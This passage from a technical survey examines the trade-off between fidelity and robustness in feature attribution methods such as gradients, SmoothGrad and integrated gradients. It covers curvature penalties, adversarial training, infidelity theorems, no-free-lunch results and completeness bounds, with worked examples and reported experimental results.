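Wang and colleagues tried to train for low curvature directly by adding a penalty to the training objective, proportional to the largest eigenvalue of a Hessian with respect to the input. This is awkward for ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. Their Hessian is zero wherever it exists, and their gradient changes only in jumps at the borders between pieces. For example, the second derivative of $|x|$ is zero at both −0.05 and 0.05, even though the gradient jumps between them. Wang and colleagues therefore use an approximate Hessian of the training loss. The loss is curved because it uses a smooth function to turn the network's outputs into probabilities. The penalty acts on the jumps only indirectly.

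The penalty still helped. They attacked 500 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, with changes designed to alter the map of scores but not the predicted class. Networks trained with the penalty produced much more stable maps than ordinary networks, on nearly every measure and for every attribution method tested, with no significant loss of accuracy. Failed attacks do not prove a Lipschitz bound, since a better attack might succeed.

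In their main comparison, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped every network on a dataset at the same accuracy (60 percent on Imagenette, 70 percent on CIFAR-10) so that differences in accuracy would not distort the maps. When they removed the cap and trained for about 200 epochs, or passes through the data, the rounder networks reached lower validation accuracy on Imagenette. They expected this, since a network that cannot learn fast variation loses whatever useful information that variation carries.

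### Adversarially trained models

Adversarial training is the most familiar way to make a model robust. For each training image, it searches for the small change that most increases the model's loss, then trains the model on the altered image. Yeh and colleagues found that every explanation method they tested had lower sensitivity and lower infidelity on an adversarially trained digit classifier than on an ordinary one.

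Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, give a curvature argument for why this should work, and then a result that limits it. Their argument concerns a model with a single layer, $f(x) = h(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ is a vector of weights and $h$ a smooth function. Its gradient is $h'(w \cdot x)\,w$. Between two inputs the gradient changes by $|h'(w \cdot y) - h'(w \cdot x)|\,\|w\|$. By the mean value theorem the first factor is at most $\sup|h''|$ times $|w \cdot (y - x)|$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

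$$\|\nabla f(y) - \nabla f(x)\| \;\le\; \sup|h''|\;\|w\|^2\;\|y - x\|.$$

For integrated gradients with baseline $u$ they obtain a Lipschitz constant of at most

$$\sup|h'|\,\|w\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sup|h''|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x - u\|.$$

The extra term with the slope $h'$ appears because integrated gradients multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so its scores change with $x$ even when the model is linear. Both formulas favour models with little curvature and small weights, but neither implies that adversarial training produces such models. That training keeps predictions steady around the training images, which constrains the outputs but not the curvature.

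The experiments used 1,000 test images from each of three image datasets, and every model in the comparison classified all of them correctly. Adversarial training made the maps sparser and more stable under Gaussian input noise that left the prediction unchanged. But it worsened relative output stability, which is the relative change in the scores divided by the change in the model's raw outputs (lower is better). For the plain gradient, the value rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on Imagenette. Integrated gradients also got worse on all three datasets.

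Bhusal and colleagues read this as a sign that the gradient still oscillates where the output hardly moves. The measure's definition may explain part of this result. For the model $c|x|$, moving the input from −0.05 to 0.1 flips the score from $-c$ to $c$, a relative change of 2 for any positive $c$, while the output changes by $0.05c$. The ratio is therefore $40/c$, so halving every slope of the model doubles it, even though the scores become more stable in absolute terms. Adversarial training makes outputs less responsive to small input changes, which raises the ratio unless the relative change in the scores shrinks to the same degree. The finding is still a limit for a user who expects nearly identical outputs to come with nearly identical explanations.

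Their remedy is to blur the network's internal feature maps slightly during adversarial training, using a fixed Gaussian filter after an early layer. This improved relative output stability over adversarial training alone in all six comparisons, by between 0.01 and 1.35, and further improved stability to input noise. Relative output stability was still worse than in the ordinary network in all six comparisons, though by only 0.01 in the closest.

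Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, dispute the assumption that robust predictions and robust explanations go together. They trained models ranging from weakly to strongly robust against attacks on the prediction, and studied how the loss behaves around each input. Robust predictions go with a flat loss, but making explanations more robust did not necessarily flatten the corresponding loss for explanations. In a summary of the work, Chen attributes robust explanations mainly to a high starting value of that loss, which an attacker then has to change by more, and concludes that flattening the loss is the wrong way to make explanations robust. This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that robust predictions automatically bring robust explanations, although the disagreement may be partly about definitions,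 because resisting a particular attack is a weaker property than having a small Lipschitz constant.

Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 89.9 to 79.9 percent on Fashion-MNIST, from 90.9 to 80.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3 to 70.8 percent on Imagenette. Also blurring the feature maps raised accuracy by less than half a point on the first two datasets and lowered it by another four points on Imagenette.

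## Fidelity measured over a neighbourhood

The gradient-matching error compares the scores with the model's slope at a single point, but users often care about larger changes. A loan applicant may want to know how another £5,000 of income would affect the prediction, and a radiologist may ask what the model would have predicted without the bright patch in one corner. Scores can predict the effects of such changes well even when they match the slope badly. In this section, unless a source uses another measure, fidelity means low infidelity, which is the mean squared error of those predictions, and robustness means low max-sensitivity.

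### The scores with the least infidelity

To measure infidelity, Yeh and colleagues subtract a random perturbation $u$ from the input and compare the drop in output that the scores predict with the actual drop:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi, x) = \mathbb{E}_u\Big[\big(u \cdot \phi(x) - [f(x) - f(x-u)]\big)^2\Big].$$

The evaluator chooses the distribution of $u$. Here $u$ might be the whole step from the input to the baseline, the same step with noise added, or a randomly placed square of pixels.

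For a fixed input, infidelity is a quadratic function of the scores, so finding the best scores is a least-squares problem. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$M\,\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[u\,(f(x) - f(x-u))\big], \qquad M = \mathbb{E}_u[u u^\top].$$

If $M$ is invertible, which means that the perturbations test every direction, there is exactly one solution. The drop in output equals $u \cdot g(x,u)$, where $g(x,u)$ is the average gradient along the straight line from $x-u$ to $x$. The best scores are therefore

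$$\phi^*(x) = M^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[u u^\top g(x,u)\big].$$

Yeh and colleagues describe this as a SmoothGrad-like average of integrated gradients, with $uu^\top$ in place of the usual smoothing weights.

Particular perturbations lead back to familiar methods. Ever smaller steps along single features give the gradient. Setting one feature at a time to zero gives occlusion, which scores a feature by the resulting drop in output (after multiplication by the input), and switching off groups of features with suitable weights gives Shapley values. If $u$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ in every feature, then $M$ is $s^2$ times the identity matrix, and Stein's lemma, a form of integration by parts, reduces the formula to

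$$\phi^*(x) = \mathbb{E}_u[\nabla f(x-u)].$$

This is SmoothGrad with noise $\sigma = s$. SmoothGrad gives up fidelity for robustness when fidelity is measured by gradient matching, but its scores are at least as faithful as any others when the measure is infidelity with Gaussian steps of the same size as its noise.

### A straight line with a ripple

The graph of $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(100x)$ looks like a straight line, but its slope, $1 + \cos(100x)$, oscillates between 0 and 2 with a period of 0.063. SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.1$ multiplies the cosine by $e^{-50}$, so its score is 1 to more than twenty decimal places.

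For a step of 0.5, the smoothed score predicts a change of 0.5. This is accurate to within 0.02, because the ripple can alter the difference between two outputs by at most that much. The gradient predicts a change of 1 at $x = 0$ and no change at $x = 0.031$, and is wrong by about 0.5 at both inputs. It is also much less robust, because its Lipschitz constant is 100 and the smoothed score's is practically zero.

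For very short steps, the comparison reverses. The table gives the root mean squared error of the two predictions, averaged over all inputs.

| Length of step | Gradient | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00004 | 0.0007 |
| 0.01 | 0.0034 | 0.0068 |
| 0.02 | 0.0126 | 0.0119 |
| 0.1 | 0.076 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.355 | 0.002 |

The two errors are equal at a step of about 0.019, a little under a third of a ripple. A user who cares about shorter steps has to give up some fidelity to get steady scores, as the two-point bound requires. For any longer step, the steadier score is also more faithful.

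With several features, the gradient can also highlight the wrong feature. Yeh and colleagues built a two-feature model whose gradient alternates between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in narrow bands. At the input $(20, 11.9)$ the gradient is $(1,0)$, which suggests that the second feature is irrelevant, but raising that feature by 4 lifts the output from 16 to 18. Averaging the gradient over a very large region gives scores close to $(0.5, 0.5)$, which correctly predict the rise of 2.

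#### Where the trade-off begins

With Gaussian perturbations of size $s$, the infidelity of any scores is

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi, x) = \mathrm{INFD}(\phi^*, x) + s^2\,\|\phi(x) - \phi^*(x)\|^2,$$

where $\phi^*$ is SmoothGrad with noise $s$. Let $\phi$ be SmoothGrad with a different noise level $\sigma$. On a wave of frequency $\omega$ in the gradient, the two methods differ by the factor

$$e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2} - e^{-s^2\omega^2/2}.$$

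The size of this factor shrinks as $\sigma$ rises towards $s$ and grows once $\sigma$ passes $s$, so the total excess infidelity over all inputs, if finite, does the same. The Lipschitz constant never increases with $\sigma$. More smoothing therefore improves fidelity without reducing robustness until the noise is as large as the changes the user cares about, and the two conflict only beyond that point. Gradient matching is the limiting case $s = 0$, where any smoothing reduces fidelity.

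#### Scores that change too fast

Yeh and colleagues also prove that oversensitive scores must have high infidelity somewhere nearby. The argument resembles the two-point bound but works in the opposite direction. Take two nearby inputs $x$ and $y$ and a fixed perturbation $u$. The actual drops in output at the two inputs differ by at most $|f(x) - f(y)| + |f(x-u) - f(y-u)|$. If the predicted drops differ by more than that, at least one prediction must be wrong, and the two errors add up to at least

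$$|u \cdot \phi(x) - u \cdot \phi(y)| - |f(x) - f(y)| - |f(x-u) - f(y-u)|.$$

For the gradient of the rippled line, with $u = 0.5$ and inputs 0 and 0.031, the predicted drops differ by 1 and the two output terms add up to about 0.06. So at least one of the errors must be 0.47 or more, and both are about 0.50.

The ripple is real, and the gradient still describes it correctly. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that common robustness metrics confuse the faults of an attribution method with those of the network it explains, and proposes a metric meant to separate them. On the rippled line, a high max-sensitivity for the gradient is evidence about the model, and it counts against the gradient only if the user wants predictions for steps longer than the ripple.

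### When smoothing provably helps

Yeh and colleagues prove two theorems about smoothing in general. They start from any scores $\phi$ and average them with a kernel $k(x,z)$, a set of non-negative weights that add up to 1 over $z$:

$$\phi_k(x) = \int \phi(z)\,k(x,z)\,dz.$$

Their first theorem bounds the max-sensitivity of the smoothed scores at $x$ by the average max-sensitivity of the original scores around $x$:

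$$\mathrm{SENS}(\phi_k, x, r) \le \int \mathrm{SENS}(\phi, z, r)\,k(x,z)\,dz.$$

The proof shifts the input by some $v$ no longer than $r$. The smoothed scores then change by the average of $\phi(z+v) - \phi(z)$, and each difference is at most the max-sensitivity at $z$. This step works only if the kernel moves with the input, so that $k(x+v, z+v) = k(x,z)$. Gaussian and uniform noise both satisfy this condition, but the theorem as printed leaves it out, and without it the bound can fail. For example, suppose the scores are 0 below 5 and 1 above, and the kernel averages them over points near 0 when $x$ is negative and over points near 10 when $x$ is positive. The original scores are constant around 0 and around 10, but the smoothed scores jump from 0 to 1 at $x = 0$.

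The theorem does not guarantee an improvement at every input. For $|x|$ at the input 0.3, the gradient is constant within a radius of 0.1, so its max-sensitivity there is zero. SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.2$ spreads the gradient's jump at zero over a wider area, so it changes by up to 0.18 within the same radius, which is below the bound of 0.27.

The second theorem is about infidelity and needs more notation. Let $\Delta_u(x) = f(x) - f(x-u)$ be the actual drop in output. Let $D(x)$ be the mean squared error of using the neighbours' scores to predict the drops at $x$:

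$$D(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z,u}\big[(u \cdot \phi(z) - \Delta_u(x))^2\big],$$

where $z$ follows the kernel around $x$. The theorem uses two constants, and it needs $D(x)$ to be positive for both to exist:

$$C_1 = \max_x \frac{\mathbb{E}_{z,u}\big[(\Delta_u(z) - \Delta_u(x))^2\big]}{D(x)}, \qquad C_2 = \max_x \frac{\mathbb{E}_u\big[\big(\mathbb{E}_z[u \cdot \phi(z) - \Delta_u(x)]\big)^2\big]}{D(x)}.$$

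$C_1$ is small when the model's drops vary much less from one neighbour to the next than the scores' predictions do. $C_2$ is never above 1, and it is small when the neighbours' errors have different signs and cancel. The theorem states that

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi_k, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \mathrm{INFD}(\phi, z)\,k(x,z)\,dz.$$

By the definition of $C_2$, the smoothed scores' infidelity at $x$ is at most $C_2 D(x)$. Let $E$ be the average infidelity around $x$. Replacing $\Delta_u(x)$ by $\Delta_u(z)$ inside the square turns $D(x)$ into $E$ and, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, lowers the value by at most $2\sqrt{C_1}\,D(x)$. Hence $D(x)(1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}) \le E$, and dividing by the bracket gives the theorem.

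The division is valid only if the bracket is positive, which requires $C_1 < 1/4$. Yeh and colleagues state the condition as $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt{2}$, which is too weak because the right-hand side is negative at $C_1 = 1/2$, and infidelity cannot be negative. The triangle inequality gives a better version of the theorem, with $(1-\sqrt{C_1})^2$ in the denominator, which holds whenever $C_1 < 1$.

For the rippled line with its gradient smoothed at $\sigma = 0.1$, the theorem's guarantee depends on $u$. When $u = 0.5$, both constants are below 0.0001, and the theorem guarantees that smoothing reduces infidelity to at most 1/17,000 of the average around $x$. When $u = 0.001$, $C_1$ is close to 1 and the theorem does not apply. No theorem could guarantee an improvement in this case, because smoothing makes predictions worse at that scale.

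### The experiments on images

Yeh and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and larger photographs (ImageNet), averaging over 50 images from each. They smoothed the scores uniformly over changes of up to 0.2 per pixel and looked for the largest change in the scores when each pixel changed by up to 0.1. In the results below, $u$ removes a random square from the image, and the scores are multiplied by the input. Each cell gives max-sensitivity followed by infidelity. Lower is better for both.

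| Scores | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 / 2.38 | 1.15 / 15.99 | 1.16 / 0.25 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.28 / 1.89 | 1.15 / 13.94 | 0.59 / 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 / 1.88 | 1.08 / 16.03 | 0.93 / 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.26 / 1.72 | 0.90 / 15.90 | 0.48 / 0.23 |
| Scores with least infidelity | 0.24 / 0.46 | 0.99 / 2.27 | 1.33 / 0.04 |

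Smoothing improved both infidelity and max-sensitivity in almost every case, and the exceptions were ties, such as the gradient's max-sensitivity on CIFAR-10. Some of the improvements in infidelity are tiny, though, and max-sensitivity was estimated from 50 random samples per image, so the true worst case may be higher.

The bottom row shows that, on ImageNet, the scores with the least infidelity were also the most sensitive of all the methods tested. Smoothing can improve both measures when the starting scores are poor on both, as plain gradients are here, but that doesn't imply that the best scores for one measure are also the best for the other.

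On the digits, the team also widened the smoothing from 0.1 to 2.0. Sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose, as the Gaussian calculation predicts.

Yeh and colleagues scaled every explanation to unit length before measuring max-sensitivity, so that a method could not look robust merely because its scores were small. For infidelity, they rescaled each explanation to make the error as small as possible. The infidelity figures therefore measure errors in the pattern of scores across pixels but not errors in their overall size, which are the only errors possible in the one-feature ripple.

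A small user study tested whether low infidelity helps people. Sixteen participants saw images with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, along with an explanation of the model's prediction, and had to identify which half the model relied on. They were right 47 percent of the time with gradients, 50 percent with SmoothGrad, 53 percent with integrated gradients and 88 percent with the scores that minimise infidelity. The perturbation used for those scores removed either the left or the right half of the image, which exactly matched the question participants had to answer. The study is therefore good evidence for choosing perturbations to suit the question, but weaker evidence that low infidelity helps in general.

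### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

The no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues also depends on the choice of perturbation. In their framework, which covers eight attribution methods, an explanation of $f$ at $x_0$ is a function $g^*$ from a simple class $\mathcal{G}$, usually the linear functions, that minimises an average loss over a neighbourhood of $x_0$. The loss can be zero only when $g$ agrees with $f$ throughout the neighbourhood (up to a constant, if the loss compares gradients).

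| Neighbourhood of the input | Match outputs | Match gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Add Gaussian noise | C-LIME | SmoothGrad |
| Add Gaussian noise, shrinking to zero | Gradient | Gradient |
| Multiply the whole input by a factor between 0 and 1 | | Integrated gradients |
| The same, with the factor approaching 1 | | Gradient × input |
| Switch features off, favouring small changes | LIME | |
| Switch features off, with Shapley weights | KernelSHAP | |
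| Switch off one feature at a time | Occlusion | |

C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous features, and KernelSHAP computes Shapley values by regression. Han and colleagues trace disagreements between methods to differences in the neighbourhood and loss they use. Such disagreements are common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

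The theorem measures how far the model is from the simple class by the worst error of the best simple function:

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\,\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}}\,\ell(f, g, x),$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all inputs and $\ell(f,g,x)$ is the loss at $x$. Suppose an explanation $g^*$ has a loss of at most $\epsilon$ throughout one neighbourhood of $x_0$. Then there is another neighbourhood in which its largest loss is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$.

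The proof takes the input $x_{\text{adv}}$ at which $g^*$ has its largest loss, and uses the straight line from $x_0$ to $x_{\text{adv}}$ as the second neighbourhood. The largest loss on that line is therefore the largest loss of $g^*$ anywhere. Since $g^*$ belongs to $\mathcal{G}$, this is at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$, the largest loss of the best function in $\mathcal{G}$.

Take $|x|$ on the interval from −1 to 1, with squared error as the loss and straight lines as the simple class. The best line is the constant $1/2$, which is never off by more than $1/2$, so $d = 1/4$. The explanation at $x_0 = 0.5$ is the line $g^*(x) = x$, which matches $|x|$ exactly for positive inputs. Its error is largest at −1, where it is off by 2, so its loss on the segment from 0.5 to −1 reaches 4.

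The proof never uses $\epsilon$, so the theorem holds for bad explanations as well as good ones and does not show that a better fit in one neighbourhood causes a worse fit elsewhere. The size of $d$ also depends on the loss. On an interval many ripples long, the rippled line stays within 0.01 of a straight line, so $d$ is 0.0001 if the loss is the squared error in outputs. If the loss is the squared error in gradients, $d$ is 1, because every constant slope differs from the true gradient by at least 1 somewhere.

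The theorem imposes no limit when the model belongs to $\mathcal{G}$, since then $d = 0$. Han and colleagues base a test on this exception, requiring a method to return the model itself when the model is simple enough to belong to $\mathcal{G}$. For $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights $w_i$ and pass. The other five return the products $w_i x_i$ and fail, though Han and colleagues show that a small change to the loss fixes integrated gradients and gradient × input.

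#### Neighbourhoods that nobody asked about

The proof uses the worst input anywhere, but a user who asks about small changes in income has no reason to care that the explanation fails for an applicant with a hundred times the income. Han and colleagues themselves conclude that once a user specifies the neighbourhood, the best explanation is the one fitted to it. Proving that an explanation fails within the region being explained requires other assumptions, such as those of Bilodeau and colleagues.

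A user may still care about two neighbourhoods at once, and their best scores can conflict. On the rippled line at $x = 0$, the best score is almost 2 for steps of about 0.001 and 1 for steps of about 0.5, so any single score misses one of them by nearly $1/2$ or more. More generally, if $\phi^*$ are the best scores for a given set of perturbations, any other scores $\phi$ have an excess infidelity of $(\phi - \phi^*)^\top M (\phi - \phi^*)$. If two sets of perturbations each test every direction, the same scores can be optimal for both only if their best scores coincide.

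Han and colleagues looked for such a conflict in practice. They trained a small neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, explained 100 of its predictions, and then altered the features each method ranked least important. If a ranking is good, altering these features should barely change the prediction. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the gradient did best. Both tests are in common use, so both neighbourhoods are of practical interest.

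The theorem may explain less of the experiment's result than it seems to. For the linear model $2x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1, 10)$, setting the features to zero changes the output by 2 and 10, so the second feature matters more. But the same amount of noise changes the output twice as much when added to the first feature as when added to the second. The two groups of methods would therefore rank the features differently here too, although $d = 0$. The life-expectancy network may also have been close to linear, since its test error was only 16 percent lower than that of a linear regression.

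### How far the criteria conflict on single inputs

Worst-case theorems do not show how much the criteria conflict on ordinary inputs. One way to find out is to optimise each criterion separately and check the effect on the other. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, did this by combining the scores of several methods, using non-negative weights that add up to 1. Infidelity and average sensitivity (the mean squared change in the scores under small random changes to the input) are both quadratic in the weights, so a standard solver can find the best weights for each image, either for one criterion or for the sum of the two.

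On a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, they measured infidelity with removed pixels set to zero, and robustness as the change in the scores relative to the change in the input (lower is better for both). Weights chosen for fidelity alone gave an infidelity of 2.82 and a robustness score of 5.73. Weights chosen for robustness alone gave 2.97 and 3.27. Weights chosen for both gave 2.83 and 3.62, which kept nearly all of the fidelity and most of the robustness. The two goals did conflict, but only mildly, at least among mixtures of existing methods.

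Averages over 500 images can hide sharper conflicts on some of them. Decker and colleagues found that the jointly optimal weight of a single method often ranged from almost 0 to almost 1 depending on the image, and that the favoured methods differed between networks.

Decker and Tresp (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Incompatibilities in Evaluation Metrics for Feature Attributions*, accordingly introduce an incompatibility index that measures the conflict between faithfulness, robustness and sparsity (giving most features no score) for each input. They use a generalized eigen-analysis to find the parts of an explanation where the trade-offs are concentrated, and report that even different versions of the same metric can lead to inconsistent conclusions.

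A generalized eigen-analysis compares two quadratic criteria. Moving the scores by $v$ away from each criterion's optimum increases one criterion by $v^\top A v$ and the other by $v^\top B v$. Solving $Av = \lambda Bv$ finds the patterns $v$ for which the ratio of these increases is most extreme. For example, suppose an evaluator always removes two pixels together and by the same amount. Raising one pixel's score and lowering the other's equally leaves infidelity unchanged, so a method can make such changes to stabilize its scores. Raising both scores changes the attribution's predictions, and any conflict between fidelity and robustness lies in that direction.

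Measures intended to test faithfulness can also conflict with each other. Suppose a model gives the phrase "not only good" a 90 percent probability of being positive. It gives "good" alone 90 percent, "only" and "not only" 50 percent each, and "not good" 10 percent. One explanation identifies "good" as the important word and another identifies "only". A sufficiency test keeps just the chosen word and ranks "good" higher, because the probability stays at 90 percent. A comprehensiveness test deletes the chosen word and ranks "only" higher, because deleting it lowers the probability by 80 points, compared with 40 for "good". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations in opposite orders like this.

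These reversals also matter outside constructed examples. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) compared many metrics, including infidelity, on several image datasets. Correlations between metrics were low, and most metrics did not rank the methods consistently across images. The paper recommends running a pilot study with many metrics on a few images before choosing a method.

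Shanklin and colleagues doubt that better measurement alone can settle the matter. They argue that each criterion depends on choices about which inputs to compare, what counts as a good result and how to combine the results, and that the general demand for faithfulness doesn't determine any of these choices. Their test case is the notice that US lenders must send to applicants they turn down, which has to state the principal reasons for the decision. They examined a bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons and found that the legal setting justified some of the choices in it and left others unresolved.

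## Scores that must add up to the model's output

A lender that has to justify a refusal may want the scores for income, debt and everything else to account for the whole difference between the model's output for this applicant, $f(x)$, and its output for a typical one, $f(x')$. Completeness is the requirement that the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In this section fidelity means completeness, or a looser version of it introduced below. Completeness fixes only the total of the scores, but where the output changes sharply the total must change with it, so the scores can't all stay steady.

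### The change that completeness forces

Write down the completeness equation for two inputs $x$ and $y$ with the same baseline, and subtract one from the other. The baseline's output cancels:

$$\sum_{i=1}^d \big[\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(y)\big] = f(x) - f(y).$$

The absolute changes in the scores add up to at least the absolute value of this sum, so

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\|_1 \;\ge\; |f(x) - f(y)|,$$

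where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute values. If a model gives one applicant 0.05 and a nearly identical applicant 0.95, the scores must move by at least 0.9 in total, whatever the method. In this norm a complete method's Lipschitz constant is at least as large as the model's own, and the scores have to jump wherever the model jumps.

Scores that match the gradient can be more or less robust than complete scores, depending on the function. For $f(x) = 100x$, the gradient is 100 everywhere and so perfectly robust, but the complete score with baseline 0 is $100x$, which changes 100 times as much as the input. For $|x|$, the gradient jumps at 0, while the complete score $|x|$ is 1-Lipschitz.

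The bound is much weaker in Euclidean distance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the Euclidean change in the scores is at least $|f(x)-f(y)|/\sqrt{d}$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $d = 150{,}528$ input numbers, so a change of 0.9 in the output forces a Euclidean change of only about 0.002 in the scores. The equal split, which gives every feature the same share of the total, attains this minimum.

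### Changes that leave the total alone

Any change in the scores consists of an equal shift in every score, which accounts for the change in the total, and a rearrangement $v$ whose entries add up to zero. The two are perpendicular, so

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\|_2^2 = \frac{(f(x)-f(y))^2}{d} + \|v\|_2^2.$$

Completeness determines the first term but does not limit the second. When the output is the same at both inputs, the bound is zero, but the scores may still change a great deal. For example, for $f(x_1,x_2) = 100x_1 - 100x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients returns $(100,-100)$ at $(1,1)$ and $(101,-101)$ at $(1.01,1.01)$. Each score changes by 1, although the output is 0 at both inputs. On other models, integrated gradients can even be discontinuous where the output is continuous.

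Attackers can exploit this freedom. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, show a photograph of a flower that an ordinary network classifies correctly before and after an attack on its integrated-gradients map. Of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels, only 0.1 percent, a single pixel, stayed in the top 1,000. (The attack held the predicted class fixed and not the exact output, so completeness may have forced a little of the change.)

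Their remedy is to penalise changes in attribution during training, and completeness shows what a weak penalty would achieve. They attribute the change in the training loss $\ell$ between an image $x$ and an altered copy $z$. If the penalty is the plain sum of those attributions, it equals $\ell(z) - \ell(x)$, and the training objective becomes

$$\ell(x) + \max_z\,[\ell(z) - \ell(x)] = \max_z \ell(z),$$

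which is ordinary adversarial training. That training therefore does control attributions, but only through their sum. Chen and colleagues point out that large changes can cancel in the sum, so the control can be weak. Adding up absolute values prevents the cancellation. For a network with one layer the two penalties lead to the same objective, because the most damaging alteration pushes every feature's contribution in the same direction. For deeper networks they can differ. On the flower, a network trained with their stronger penalty kept about 60 percent of its top 1,000 pixels under attack.

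Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, leave the model alone and reduce the rearrangement in the scores. Their method follows the path from baseline to input in small steps and divides each step's change in output among the features, using weights

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)},$$

where $g_i$ is the partial derivative for feature $i$ at that step. The weights add up to 1, so the scores are complete by construction. As the temperature $\tau$ grows, the method approaches the equal split.

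For a small change in the input, the change in the scores is the sum of a model-response term, in which the weights stay fixed, and a weight-variation term. The changes in the weights add up to zero, so the weight-variation term never affects the total, and the whole change that completeness requires is in the model-response term. An upper bound on the weight-variation term is proportional to $1/\tau$, while the bound on the model-response term does not depend on $\tau$.

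On a ResNet-101 image network with $\tau = 3$, max-sensitivity fell from 0.69 for integrated gradients to 0.00009. Much of that drop may reflect smaller, more evenly spread scores. A measure that divides by the size of the scores fell from 30.3 to 1.07, which is still a large improvement. In tests that remove or restore pixels in order of score, the method did about as well as the best competitor. Those tests use only the ranking of the scores. At each step the weights rank the features by $g_i^2$ at any temperature, so nearly equal scores can do well on these tests. Myana and colleagues found that fidelity and the ability to locate objects declined at high temperatures.

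### When an attack changes the predicted class

Completeness is more informative about attacks on the prediction itself. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, consider a classifier with an output $f_c$ for each class $c$ and a complete explanation $\phi^c$ of each output. An attack moves the input from $x$ to $z$ and the prediction from class $A$ to class $B$. Applying the bound to both outputs gives

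$$\|\phi^A(x) - \phi^A(z)\|_1 + \|\phi^B(x) - \phi^B(z)\|_1 \;\ge\; [f_A(x) - f_A(z)] + [f_B(z) - f_B(x)].$$

The right-hand side equals $[f_A(x) - f_B(x)] + [f_B(z) - f_A(z)]$. The second bracket cannot be negative, because $B$ leads at $z$. The two explanations together must therefore change by at least $f_A(x) - f_B(x)$, the margin by which $A$ leads at $x$.

This margin does not depend on the size of the perturbation. Suppose $A$ leads by 5 to 2, and an attacker leaves $f_A$ at 5 but raises $f_B$ to 5.1. The explanation for $A$ need not change, but the explanation for $B$ must change by at least 3.1. Earlier researchers had found it fairly easy to fool a classifier while keeping its explanation intact. Boopathy and colleagues trace this to checking the explanation for only one class.

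They tested how close an attack can get to the bound when the explanations are class activation maps, which are coarse maps from a network's last convolutional layer. These maps also satisfy completeness and take less computation than integrated gradients. On MNIST, the median change in the explanations was 9.82, and the median bound was 8.11. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 4.36 and 3.54.

The bound also implies that if no perturbation of a given size can change the two explanations by as much as the margin, none can change the class. Boopathy and colleagues therefore trained networks to keep their explanations steady, without the usual adversarial loss. Under attacks of 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 27 percent with this training, 17 percent with adversarial training and 6 percent with ordinary training. Penalising changes in only the true class's explanation gave 6.5 percent.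 On MNIST, at the perturbation size used in training, adversarial training did better, with 89 percent accuracy against 79.

The margin argument gives no bound when the attacker keeps the class the same, because there is no second class. Boopathy and colleagues also ran attacks of this kind. On an ordinary MNIST network, the rank correlation between the maps before and after the attack fell to 0.37 when each pixel could change by 0.2, and to −0.09 at 0.3. With their training it was 0.94 and 0.91, an improvement the margin theorem does not explain.

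### Scores that stay constant within a region

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one, with $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, propose that an explanation should depend only on the region's $w$ and $b$, so it is constant within each region. They call this property weak dependence on the input. The gradient satisfies this property, which is a strict form of robustness inside a region but allows jumps at the borders.

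No attribution method can satisfy both weak dependence and completeness on a piecewise-linear model that has a region where $w$ is not zero. Such a region contains two inputs with different outputs. Weak dependence keeps the scores constant within the region, so their sum is the same at both inputs and cannot equal both outputs. The result covers every linear model that is not constant.

The conflict with linear models suggests that the demand is too strict. A reader who knows the weights of $f(x) = w \cdot x$ can multiply them by the inputs and add the results to get the output. Complete scores have already done the multiplication, so they must move with $x$. (*Feature Attribution from First Principles* makes this precise for methods that also satisfy sensitivity and linearity: *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that their scores equal gradient × input plus a remainder,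 which vanishes for linear models.)

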